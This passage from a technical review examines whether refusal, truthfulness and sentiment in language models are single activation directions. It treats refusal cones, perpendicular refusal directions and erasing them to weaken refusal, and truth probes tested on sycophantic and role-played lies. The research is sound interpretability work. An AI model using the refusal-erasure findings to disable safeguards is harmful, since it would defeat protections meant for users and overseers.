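$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from zero. With two vectors, this is a quarter of a plane, and with three it looks like one corner of a room, extending outwards forever. The coefficients can't be negative because reversing a refusal vector would push against refusal. In practice, the length also has a limit, beyond which the model stops writing sensibly.

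Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest of these directions became less effective, and this happened sooner in small Qwen models than in large ones. Larger models may have more room for perpendicular directions, since each activation has 5,120 numbers in the largest Qwen model they tested and 1,536 in the smallest.

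A cone is weaker evidence for several mechanisms than it first appears. In the earlier example, where the model refuses if $a$ and $b$ add up to more than 4, every direction between $a$ and $b$ passes both tests. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, but the decision depends only on the sum, which can be measured with the single direction halfway between $a$ and $b$.

This explanation becomes less plausible as the cone gains dimensions. Suppose the same total of 6 comes equally from five perpendicular signals. Erasing one of them leaves 4.8, so the model still refuses, and only erasing a direction nearer the middle of the cone would stop the refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues observed that directions at the edges of a cone tend to fail first. Part of the five-dimensional structure may therefore be a wide region around one decisive direction, although a simple sum doesn't explain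 the edge directions that still work well.

### Perpendicular but not independent

Wollschläger and colleagues also questioned whether perpendicular directions are independent. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, erasing $r$ from an activation leaves the amount of $v$ in that activation unchanged. But later layers compute new activations from the altered one. If a later layer adds $v$ in proportion to the amount of $r$ in its input, erasing $r$ before that layer also reduces how much $v$ it adds. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and erasing either one reduced the amount of the other in later layers.

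They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$ in a normal run, and let $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ be the activation at the same layer when $\mu$ has been erased throughout the model. Then $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos\bigl(x^{(l)}, \lambda\bigr) = \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}, \mu\bigr) = \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\bigr).$$

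Erasing one direction must not change how strongly the activations point along the other. In practice, the researchers could only meet this condition approximately, and they did so at the last token of harmful prompts.

They found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of one another, and erasing any one of them still affected refusal more than erasing a random direction did. The effect shrank with each new direction. The model may have only a few such directions, or the search may have become harder because each new direction had to be nearly independent of all the earlier ones.

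Directions found by searching for effects may not be ones the model normally uses. Wollschläger and colleagues did show that specially optimized text could change how much of one independent direction appeared in the activations. They acknowledge that they derived all their directions from the same set of target responses, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Are the extra directions copies?

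All these directions could still be redundant copies of a single refusal signal. A model might well hold the same information in several places, which would explain why so many vectors push it towards refusal. Whether the evidence supports this depends on what kind of copy we mean.

If the copies were backups, each sufficient to cause refusal, the model would still refuse after one was erased. Erasing one of the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found was often enough to affect refusal, so those directions are unlikely to be pure backups. Backups may still exist elsewhere. Joad and colleagues cite work on refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones.

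A relay is more plausible for some directions. In a relay, one layer writes a signal along $r$, and a later layer reads it and writes the same information along $v$. The perpendicular pair in Gemma behaved like this. Differences of means from different layers may do so too, because erasing several of them together worked no better than erasing one. But the effects of the representationally independent directions grew when the researchers erased several at once, so these directions look more like separate contributions to one decision than copies of it.

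The best support for the reply is Joad and colleagues' analysis with sparse autoencoders. For each of the 11 categories, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that were most active on refused harmful prompts relative to answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features were on all 11 lists. They concluded that the 11 directions are different mixtures of a shared core, with some features specific to a topic or style.

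That core may be smaller than the overlap suggests. Most categories used the same harmless prompts, so a feature could rank highly in many lists just because it was inactive on those prompts. Each list also had 1,000 features, and because the features fire rarely, those near the bottom may have tiny or tied scores. Still, vectors made from only the top ten features of each category also pushed the models towards refusal, much more strongly than randomly selected features did.

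A shared core would explain why different vectors have similar effects on whether the model declines, but not why one vector makes Gemma say it has no body and another makes it object to a crime. Nor would it explain why adding a harmfulness vector changes the model's judgement of a request while adding a refusal vector doesn't. Exact copies of one vector would not have such different effects. The evidence fits better with several representations that feed into a common tendency to decline. A test that counts only refusals would miss most of the differences between them.

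## Is truthfulness one direction?

Truth is easier to study than refusal in one respect, because a researcher can label a statement true or false without checking how the model responds to it. Truth is also an unusually clear example of a concept whose representation has a second dimension, which appears when some statements contain the word "not".

### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built sets of simple statements. Each set used one template and covered one topic, such as which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. They recorded the activations of Llama 2 models at the full stop and ran PCA on each set. In the 13 and 70 billion parameter models, the first two components clearly separated true statements from false ones. The first component for cities also separated true from false statements on several other topics.

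Little besides truth varied within each set, by design. This makes truth easy to see, but also means that a large first component partly reflects how the statements were written. When the activation was read at the last word instead of the full stop, the leading components sometimes captured the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

True and false statements about cities separated along one axis, while their negated versions separated along a roughly perpendicular one. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the original probes with a classifier that sees only the wording. A probe trained on "larger than" statements was right about only 7% of "smaller than" statements in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. Probes trained on both kinds of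 statement were right about 97% of Spanish translations in both models, while the wording-only classifier was right about 49%.

Marks and Tegmark suggested that the models represent two features, truth and "close association". The features match in plain statements like "Beijing is in China", which is true and mentions a closely associated pair. They differ under negation, since "Beijing is not in China" mentions the same pair but is false. A probe trained only on plain statements can use either feature, but one trained on statements and their opposites has to use truth. Probes trained on both did transfer better.

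They also checked whether the probes were just detecting likely text. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones, such as negated statements about cities.

To test the effect on behaviour, they added the difference of means to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how the model labelled the statements. With a vector from plain and negated city statements, adding it moved the 13B model's labelling of false statements 85% of the way to its usual labelling of true ones, and subtracting it moved the labelling of true statements 97% of the way to that of false ones. A logistic regression probe's direction achieved only 33% and 52%, although the probe classified statements about as well. But the difference of means between likely and unlikely text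 achieved 70% and 54%, so a large effect on the labels doesn't show that a vector represents truth.

### Four averages and two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negated statements with two directions, a general truth direction and one that depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. A crossed design with four kinds of statement separates them:

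| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Paris is in France | Paris is in Italy |
| Negated | Paris is not in Italy | Paris is not in France |

Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The average activation in each cell is then

$$\mu_p + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ the polarity direction. The average for each polarity, $\mu_p$, contains the topic and the effect of the word "not" itself. *Social Priors* (2026), which uses this method on Qwen3-32B, removes each dataset's average before fitting the directions. Subtracting the false average from the true one in each row also removes it:

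$$t_A = 2(t_G + t_P), \qquad t_N = 2(t_G - t_P).$$

Here $t_A$ is the difference for affirmative statements and $t_N$ the difference for negated ones. Adding and subtracting these gives

$$t_G = \frac{t_A + t_N}{4}, \qquad t_P = \frac{t_A - t_N}{4}.$$

In this table, $t_P$ shows whether the city and the country belong together, which is Marks and Tegmark's "close association". The product $\tau p$ is $+1$ for both sentences about Paris and France, and $-1$ for both about Paris and Italy. The name "polarity direction" is slightly misleading, because $t_P$ doesn't show whether a statement contains "not". The product is an interaction, like the one between the answer label and the word "Banana".

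This model has four unknown vectors, so it fits any four averages exactly. Any two vectors lie in a plane, so finding that $t_A$ and $t_N$ do is no evidence for two dimensions. The length of $t_P$ relative to $t_G$ matters, as does whether the same two directions work on new topics.

If $t_A$ and $t_N$ are equally long, $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular and

$$\cos(t_A, t_N) = \frac{\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2}{\lVert t_G \rVert^2 + \lVert t_P \rVert^2}.$$

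The cosine is negative when $t_P is the longer vector, zero when the two have equal length, and close to 1 when $t_P$ is much shorter. Marks and Tegmark saw this progression across the layers of the 13B model. Plain and negated city statements separated in opposite directions in early layers, then along perpendicular directions, and finally along the same direction.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance $t_G$ and $t_P$ each explained in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% and $t_G$ about 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more and $t_P$'s share was falling. Probes trained on affirmative city statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near zero on negated city statements, meaning they ranked almost every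 true statement below the false ones.

Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional plane belongs to a transitional stage of processing. If so, the number of dimensions depends on the layer. A study of an early layer might find one main direction that mostly represents association, and a study of a later layer might find one that mostly represents truth.

### When the first component is polarity

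Vicidomini used the same crossed design on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, an axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts, but only 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated facts. The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415, so $t_P$ was longer than $t_G$.

He then ran SVD on true–false pairs of both polarities, this time at layer 15. Although every pair contrasted a true statement with a false one, the first component had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

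The equations above explain why. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs, and ignoring other variation, the second moment of the differences is

$$4\,t_G t_G^\top + 4\,t_P t_P^\top.$$

The first uncentred component lies along the longer of $t_G$ and $t_P$. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ are equally long, the share along $t_P$ is $(1 - \cos(t_A, t_N))/2$, or about 71% for a cosine of −0.415. Centring makes the problem worse, as it did for the differences $3a \pm b$, because it removes $t_G$. Polarity then explains 100% of the variance in any layer where $t_P$ isn't zero.

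Vicidomini presents the result as a way to find the polarity direction without labelling which statements are negated. It works well for this, but it also shows that the first component of a varied set of pairs may not represent the concept the pairs were meant to isolate.

### How much a single axis misses

Vicidomini also compared the first component with a full linear probe on other kinds of fact. These results come from layer 16 of the same model. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows how much of the first component's error (one minus the AUC) the probe eliminated.

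| Pairs | Axis AUC | Probe AUC | Gap | Error eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 | 82% |
| 250 from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 | 30% |
| 250 from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 | 56% |

The well-known facts include capitals and chemical symbols. CounterFact contains many obscure ones, such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure, and the model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of 200. TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions. Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model doesn't know the facts, and still more when the facts are of different kinds.

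The evidence about knowledge is weak. The gap grew by only 0.011 between the first two rows, while he estimates the sampling error of a single AUC at about 0.022 with 250 pairs. That error would be larger with 45 pairs. The error of a gap should be smaller than that of two separate AUCs, because both readings use the same pairs, but he didn't estimate it. As a share of the axis's error, the probe's advantage was actually greatest on the well-known facts.

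He also reports that the gap shrinks within each model family as models know more. This holds for the two Llama 3.2 models, where the gap fell from 0.141 to 0.118 as the share of known facts rose from 36% to 42%. But the Gemma model that knew slightly less had a much smaller gap than the other Gemma model, 0.007 against 0.098. In the two Granite models, the gap barely changed (0.144 and 0.150) while the share of known facts rose from 26% to 34%.

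The evidence about different kinds of fact is better. Vicidomini computed a separate truth axis for each of 33 relations, such as a person's citizenship or a product's manufacturer. If all 33 axes lay near one line, he could choose their signs so that every pair had a positive cosine. But in 2% to 31% of all triples, depending on the model, no choice of signs makes all three cosines positive. Some of these conflicts probably come from noise in relations the model hasn't learned, but the arrangement of the axes was similar across all 14 models, which noise alone would not produce.

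An earlier analysis of eight relations in Qwen shows what pooling can do. The pooled axis had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for continents, which pointed against the axes for languages. Vicidomini's explanation is that the relation with the longest and most consistent differences captures the pooled direction. (These sentences had no full stop, which changes the axis considerably.)

### Seven attempts to refute one dimension

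Vicidomini nevertheless argues that on facts the model knows, truth is essentially one-dimensional. He tried to refute this seven times by looking for a richer structure that separated true from false better than the axis:

| Structure tested | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Angle in the plane of the first two components | Well known | AUC 0.928, against 0.938 for the axis |
| Position along a fixed axis at every layer | Well known | 0.923, against 0.938 |
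| The same, with position and distance from zero left uncompressed | Harder | 0.642, against 0.627 |
| A separate probe at each layer, combined | Harder | 0.646, against 0.627 |
| Angle alone | CounterFact, TruthfulQA and a mix | 0.504 to 0.584 |
| Distance from zero alone | The same | 0.543 to 0.560 |
| Separate clusters in the first three components | The same | Clusters overlapped |

None of these improved the AUC by more than 0.02. Because of the first test, he also withdrew his earlier theory that falsehood was a rotation in the plane of the first two components. A classifier given both components also did no better than the axis (0.931).

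This is good evidence that the structures he tried don't matter much, but it doesn't rule out other structure off the axis. Only the first two tests used well-known facts, and they used only 45 pairs. The tests within a single layer didn't go past the third component, but the work on languages and refusal showed that readable information can lie in directions that PCA ranks near the bottom. The full probe could use all of these directions, and on the same 45 pairs it eliminated about four-fifths of the axis's error.

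A linear probe can outperform the first component even if truth has only one dimension. The probe also scores each activation along a single direction, so its advantage shows only that the first component isn't the best direction for reading truth. Suppose truth moves activations by $\tau$ along $a$, and an unrelated feature adds a random amount $n$ along both $a$ and a perpendicular direction $b$. The score along $a$ is $\tau + n$ and the score along $b$ is $n$, so subtracting the second from the first recovers $\tau$, even though $b$ contains no information about truth. Marks and Tegmark used a correction of this kind, multiplying the difference of means by the inverse covariance when the test data resembled the training data.

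Polarity is a bigger problem for the claim. Vicidomini made both sentences in each pair affirmative so that negation would not interfere. The average difference between such pairs is $2(t_G + t_P)$, a single vector, and no analysis of those pairs can separate its two parts. He acknowledges that a real second dimension appears when the data include both polarities, so his conclusion applies at most to affirmative statements. Even for those, the axis mixes $t_G$ and $t_P$, which is why it failed so badly on negated facts.

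Vicidomini is an independent researcher working alone, and he tested no model with more than about 3 billion parameters. Larger models may well represent truthfulness more simply. In Marks and Tegmark's plots, the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but shared in the 70B one.

### Transfer between tasks

If a model represented truth along a single direction, a probe trained on one task should work on others. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes such transfer as still difficult, and the number of dimensions that represent truth as an active research question.

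Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Such probes could pick up how hard a question was, and not only whether a statement was true. They transferred between the general-knowledge datasets but otherwise mostly failed to transfer. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the pair for two of the trivia datasets was above 0.7. When the researchers limited each probe to a few coordinates of the activation, most pairs shared fewer than 15% of those coordinates.

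*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found even lower cosines between the directions that mark correct answers on three benchmarks. No cosine exceeded 0.31 in any of five models, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value.

"Orthogonal" is too strong for many of these results. Two random directions in an activation of 3,584 numbers, the size in Azizian and colleagues' main model, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 indicates a substantial shared part. Probes that use few coordinates can also differ because, when several coordinates contain nearly the same information, small changes in the data can decide which one the probe keeps. The failures of transfer are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on how one measures angles.

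Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes can fail even within a single topic. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain city statements worked after the early layers on negated statements and on two facts joined by "and". They failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Even a probe trained on these counting statements reached an AUC of only about 0.75, and performance began to drop when the list had three cities. The model may not have computed the right count, in which case its activations would hold little information about whether the statement was true. Poulis and colleagues left the comparison with the model's own performance to future work.

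The wording of the prompt also mattered. Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it produced truth directions that had low cosines with the old ones. Probes trained on arithmetic now worked almost perfectly on simple facts, which they had not done before. This could be because the activation now contained the answer the model was about to give, as in the multiple-choice experiments described earlier. But the directions also agreed between prompts that asked for "True/False" and prompts that asked for "Yes/No", so one particular answer word can't fully explain the result.

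*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that negation and switching to a different text collection caused probes to fail on medical questions, while switching between formal and informal language mostly did not.

### Training on many kinds of truth

A probe can fail to transfer even if a general direction exists, because training on one task does not favor that direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and on several kinds of lying. Probes trained on any one kind of truth transferred well to the other four, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on two sets of lies. In one set, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the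 prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also argued for a general direction in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly between tasks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model in which a truth probe failed because, in its training contexts, the truth could not be distinguished from the answer the model had been told to give. A probe trained on mixed contexts recovered the truth perfectly.

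Learning such a direction would also plausibly help a model predict text. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so the accuracy of a text so far is evidence about what comes next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data with this property. The model first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

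A single probe trained on several tasks can succeed even if the tasks share no truth direction. Suppose seven tasks have perpendicular truth directions, and statements from one task don't vary along the directions of the others. The sum of the seven directions then separates true from false on every task, although its cosine with each direction is only 0.38. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this. Training one probe on all seven of their datasets worked about as well as adding up seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than using the right probe for each task.

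Leaving a task out of training is a better test. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. Liu and colleagues reported transfer after training on many more datasets, which may explain the difference. In Ying and colleagues' study, probes transferred among the five kinds of truth without joint training, so those kinds must share something. The case for one direction that also covers lying is weaker. In the dishonest-person set, the labels are the reverse of literal truth, so a direction that works both there and on ordinary facts must include an interaction between truth and context, much as $t_P$ includes one between truth and the word "not".

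Ying and colleagues also compared probes in a way that takes account of how activations vary. For probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ and test data with covariance $\Sigma$, they computed

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This formula predicted transfer almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$), whereas the ordinary cosine did much worse (0.56). The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success is not very surprising, but it shows why ordinary cosines can mislead. If $w_A = a + b$ and $w_B = a - b$, with $a$ and $b$ perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is zero. But if activations don't vary along $b$, the two probes rank every statement identically.

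Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. They trained a probe on all the datasets, deleted its direction, trained another, and repeated this until they had five perpendicular directions, each accurate across all the datasets. After they deleted these shared directions, each kind of truth still had directions that worked for it and hardly at all for the others. They acknowledge that this procedure isn't ideal for erasing a concept. As with the retrained harm probes, incomplete deletion could account for some of the five shared directions, so their number isn't a count of dimensions. Incomplete deletion explains the specific directions less easily.

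The general direction did worse than the specific ones at changing behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along specific directions slightly increased the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones, by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The test contained only factual questions, which favoured directions learned from facts. Still, Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may just combine specific ones that the model uses, as in the example with seven tasks.

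In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) used the method for finding refusal cones to look for truth cones. They asked models to judge simple factual statements with "Yes" or "No", and looked for directions that made the models answer "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true ones when erased. In Qwen2.5-7B, cones of one to five dimensions all switched 100% of the answers. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 100% with two dimensions to 27% with five.

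Like the refusal cones, these directions may reflect a single decision that sums several signals. Any direction that makes the model more likely to say "Yes" also does better on the test, whatever it represents. Asking the models whether each statement is false would swap the correct answers and show whether the directions represent truth or just make "Yes" more likely.

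## Is sentiment one direction?

Negation gives truth a second dimension, but it doesn't seem to do the same for sentiment. When GPT-2 small processes "You never fail", the activation at "fail" starts on the negative side of a sentiment direction and moves to the positive side in later layers. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 negated examples, and 78% to 100% of them switched sides, depending on the method used to compute the direction. Later papers often cite this work as evidence that sentiment is one direction, but Tigges and colleagues wrote only that a single direction "mostly captures" it.

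### Five methods of finding the direction

Tigges and colleagues filled a template with favourable or unfavourable words, as in "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and recorded the activation at the adjective. They then computed a direction in five ways. The first three were the difference of means, PCA and a linear probe. The fourth split the activations into two clusters without using labels and took the line between the cluster centres. The fifth, distributed alignment search, trained a direction so that swapping activations along it between a favourable and an unfavourable text changed the model's prediction as much as possible.

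In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between these five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues reasonably took them to be noisy estimates of the same direction, but a cosine of 0.73 is a loose match, because only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

The directions also differed in their effects. In Pythia-1.4B, the researchers swapped activations along each direction between real film reviews with opposite sentiment. Swaps along the direction from distributed alignment search reversed 54% of the model's predictions, while swaps along the other four reversed 12% to 17%. One explanation is that the other four directions have larger components that don't affect the prediction.

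The erasure test used Pythia-2.8B and one-sentence film reviews. Tigges and colleagues kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Erasing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered it to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so erasure removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Erasing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

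Erasing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, or 36% of the model's accuracy above chance. Commas carry no sentiment themselves, so the model seems to store a summary of the preceding phrase there. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points. This suggests that nearly everything the model used at commas for this task lay along that one direction.

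The phrase "mostly captures" doesn't explain the remaining 24% of above-chance accuracy. The estimated direction may have been slightly wrong, or the model may represent sentiment along other directions too. Tigges and colleagues tried distributed alignment search with more dimensions, and the share of reversed predictions on real reviews fell from 54% with one dimension to 49% with two and 39% with three. But they trained the extra dimensions on the same template, where only the adjective and verb change. If a second dimension matters only in formal or sarcastic reviews, this training could not have found it. They asked whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or "merely the first principal component" of the directions used in different tasks.

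### The same events in different styles

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, varied some of what that template had held constant. They had GPT-4o write short descriptions of everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, with a good and a bad outcome for each. GPT-4o wrote both versions in eight styles, four defined by tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four by audience (specialists, the general public, children and peers). For example, the formal complaint about the restaurant says the change was "inadequately communicated", and the casual one mentions "a confusing message". The 221 events, each with two outcomes in eight styles, made 3,536 texts.

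The experiments used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, with either the last token's activation or the average activation over the text. Each pair's difference was the favourable text's activation minus the unfavourable one's. The average difference over 155 events gave a shared sentiment direction, which was tested on 33 other events.

The average differences for the new events lined up closely with this direction, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. Yet the direction held only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference. Removing it left 83% to 91% of the difference's length. (Length falls less than squared length, so a direction with 30% of the squared length takes away only about 16% of the length.)

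Both results can be true because averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. In the earlier example, the shared direction accounted for only 20% of each difference, yet the average over 33 pairs had a cosine of about 0.94 with that direction. Here each average covered 33 events in four styles, so the observed cosines are roughly what we would expect even if most of each difference was unrelated to the shared direction.

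### What subtraction leaves

A simple model helps to interpret the other 70% to 83%. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a good outcome and $-1$ for a bad one. For event $e$ in style $u$, suppose the activation is

$$h = a_e + t_u + s\,(b + g_u) + \text{wording},$$

where $a_e$ comes from the event, $t_u$ from the style, and $b$ from the sentiment that all styles share. The vector $g_u$ is the way style $u$ changes the expression of sentiment, and it averages to zero over the styles. The last term is whatever is specific to one text. The difference within a pair is then

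$$d = 2b + 2g_u + \text{remaining wording}.$$

Both texts in a pair have the same style, so $t_u$ cancels in their difference. Removing the shared direction takes away $b$ and leaves $g_u$ and the wording. If enthusiasm only made sentiment stronger, $g_u$ would point along $b$ and would disappear too. A style therefore shows up in what is left only if it changes the direction of the difference, not just its length.

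Du and colleagues tested whether the leftovers contain any such pattern. They averaged the leftovers for each tone over the training events, then assigned each test leftover to the tone with the nearest average. For a baseline, they shuffled the tone labels within each event, which keeps the texts the same but breaks any link between leftover and tone. Accuracy with the real labels exceeded the 95th percentile of accuracy with shuffled labels by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone, and by 5 to 33 points in the same test for audience.

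So $g_u$ isn't zero. But with four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, and the 95th percentile was probably around 30%. That would put the actual accuracy between about 35% and 70%, which suggests that wording often outweighs style in an individual leftover.

They also describe the leftover structure as compact. For each set of four styles, they took the four average leftovers at the last token and subtracted their common mean. One direction accounted for 67% to 82% of the squared length, and two accounted for 90% to 95%. However, four centred vectors span at most three dimensions, so the top direction would account for at least 33% and the top two for at least 67% even if there were no pattern. The percentages describe averages over 155 events, so an individual leftover could lie mostly outside these dimensions.

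Repeating the calculation on separate events gives better evidence. The dimensions found in the training events captured the pattern in the test events much better than dimensions computed from shuffled labels. The individual styles also had reproducible directions in 183 of the 184 combinations of model layer and style family.

### Erasure and steering

In the erasure test, Du and colleagues deleted either the three tone dimensions or the three audience dimensions from the leftovers of the test events. This reduced their measures of how well the leftovers separated the styles to between 46% and 64% of the original values. Deleting three random directions had almost no effect, and deleting dimensions computed from shuffled labels left the measures at 97% to 99% of the original values.

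The researchers applied this erasure to stored difference vectors, not to a running model. It confirms that the same dimensions distinguish styles in new events, but it can't show that a model uses them. (The random control is also easy to beat, because three directions out of several thousand usually hold very little of anything.)

They did intervene on a running model in the steering test, but only on Llama. Each prompt described an event and its outcome and asked for a sentence in one tone, while the steering vector pushed towards another. They kept the 152 of 160 cases in which the unsteered sentence had the requested tone. They then compared each steered sentence with four alternatives: no steering, a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone. GPT-4o judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 564 of the 608 comparisons (92.8%), and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 93.6%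 of them. Of the 152 steered sentences, 150 (98.7%) kept the requested sentiment.

This shows that the tone vectors work, but these vectors are not the leftovers. The researchers computed each tone's vector by averaging over its favourable and unfavourable texts and subtracting the average of all four tones. In the model above, averaging over $s = +1$ and $s = -1$ cancels $b + g_u$ and keeps $t_u$, which subtraction within pairs had already removed. The experiment therefore shows that Llama has directions for tone in general, but it provides little evidence about whether tone changes how Llama represents sentiment.

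The 98.7% is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the prompt stated the outcome and told the model not to change it. A more relevant test would be to steer with the formal version of $g_u$ and check whether formal sentences become more favourable.

### Is the leftover part of sentiment?

When sentiment reverses, $g_u$ reverses too. Among formal texts, it separates good outcomes from bad ones, much as the second axis did for restaurant reviews in the earlier example. We could still define sentiment as only what a formal complaint and a casual complaint have in common, which would make $b$ sentiment and $g_u$ something else, but anyone trying to erase sentiment from a model would have to remove both. Some of the accuracy that remained after Tigges and colleagues erased their direction might come from $g_u$, though nobody has tested this.

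A less interesting possibility is that $g_u$ mostly reflects vocabulary. Formal complaints use words like "inadequately", while casual ones use words like "confusing". A model that keeps track of the words in a text would produce different leftovers for the two tones, even if it represented how favourable a text is in the same way for both.

Vocabulary can carry a lot of this kind of information. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) built emotion vectors by averaging the token embeddings of stories, without running the model. The leading component of these vectors correlated at about 0.5 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Applying Du and colleagues' analysis to token embeddings would show how much of the leftover depends on more than which words appear in the text.

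Another possible objection is that GPT-4o wrote every text from short definitions of the styles, and it may have repeated the same stock phrases within each style. The test events would contain those phrases too, so testing on new events or shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal the problem. Du and colleagues checked one direction on 40 sentences by a human writer, and it ordered the formal and casual versions correctly in 18 of 20 pairs. But this was again the general direction for tone, so the check provides little evidence about the leftovers.

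van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, show that the writer can matter. They computed emotion vectors for two models from stories written by each of those models. The first component matched human ratings of pleasantness well whoever wrote the stories, with peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83. The second component matched ratings of excitement at up to 0.45 with one writer's stories, but at no more than 0.21 with the other's. If the same holds here, the shared sentiment direction is probably safe from the objection, and the weaker structure around it is more doubtful.

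### Sentiment in a wider emotion space

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how calm or excited they are). Joy and contentment are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Sentiment roughly corresponds to valence, so a contrast between favourable and unfavourable texts may capture one dimension of a larger space.

Hollowell measured this larger space in six Gemma 2 models, using vectors for 171 emotions. The first component explained 27% to 32% of the variance and correlated with valence ratings at 0.71 to 0.78. The second explained 13% to 14% and tracked arousal less reliably. The participation ratio was between 6.9 and 8.4.

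In the larger models, the first component explained less of the variance but matched valence just as well. Valence stands out here partly because each vector averages about 1,200 stories on the same set of topics. *TOPol* (2025) reports that within a single topic, the directions of greatest variance are usually not the sentiment axis.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports a much higher count, with a participation ratio of about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma 2 9B. It measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier could tell them apart, and average accuracy was above 90%. If every pair were equally easy to separate, the 20 emotions would all be the same distance apart, which requires 19 equally large dimensions. The high count may therefore mainly reflect the classifier's high accuracy.

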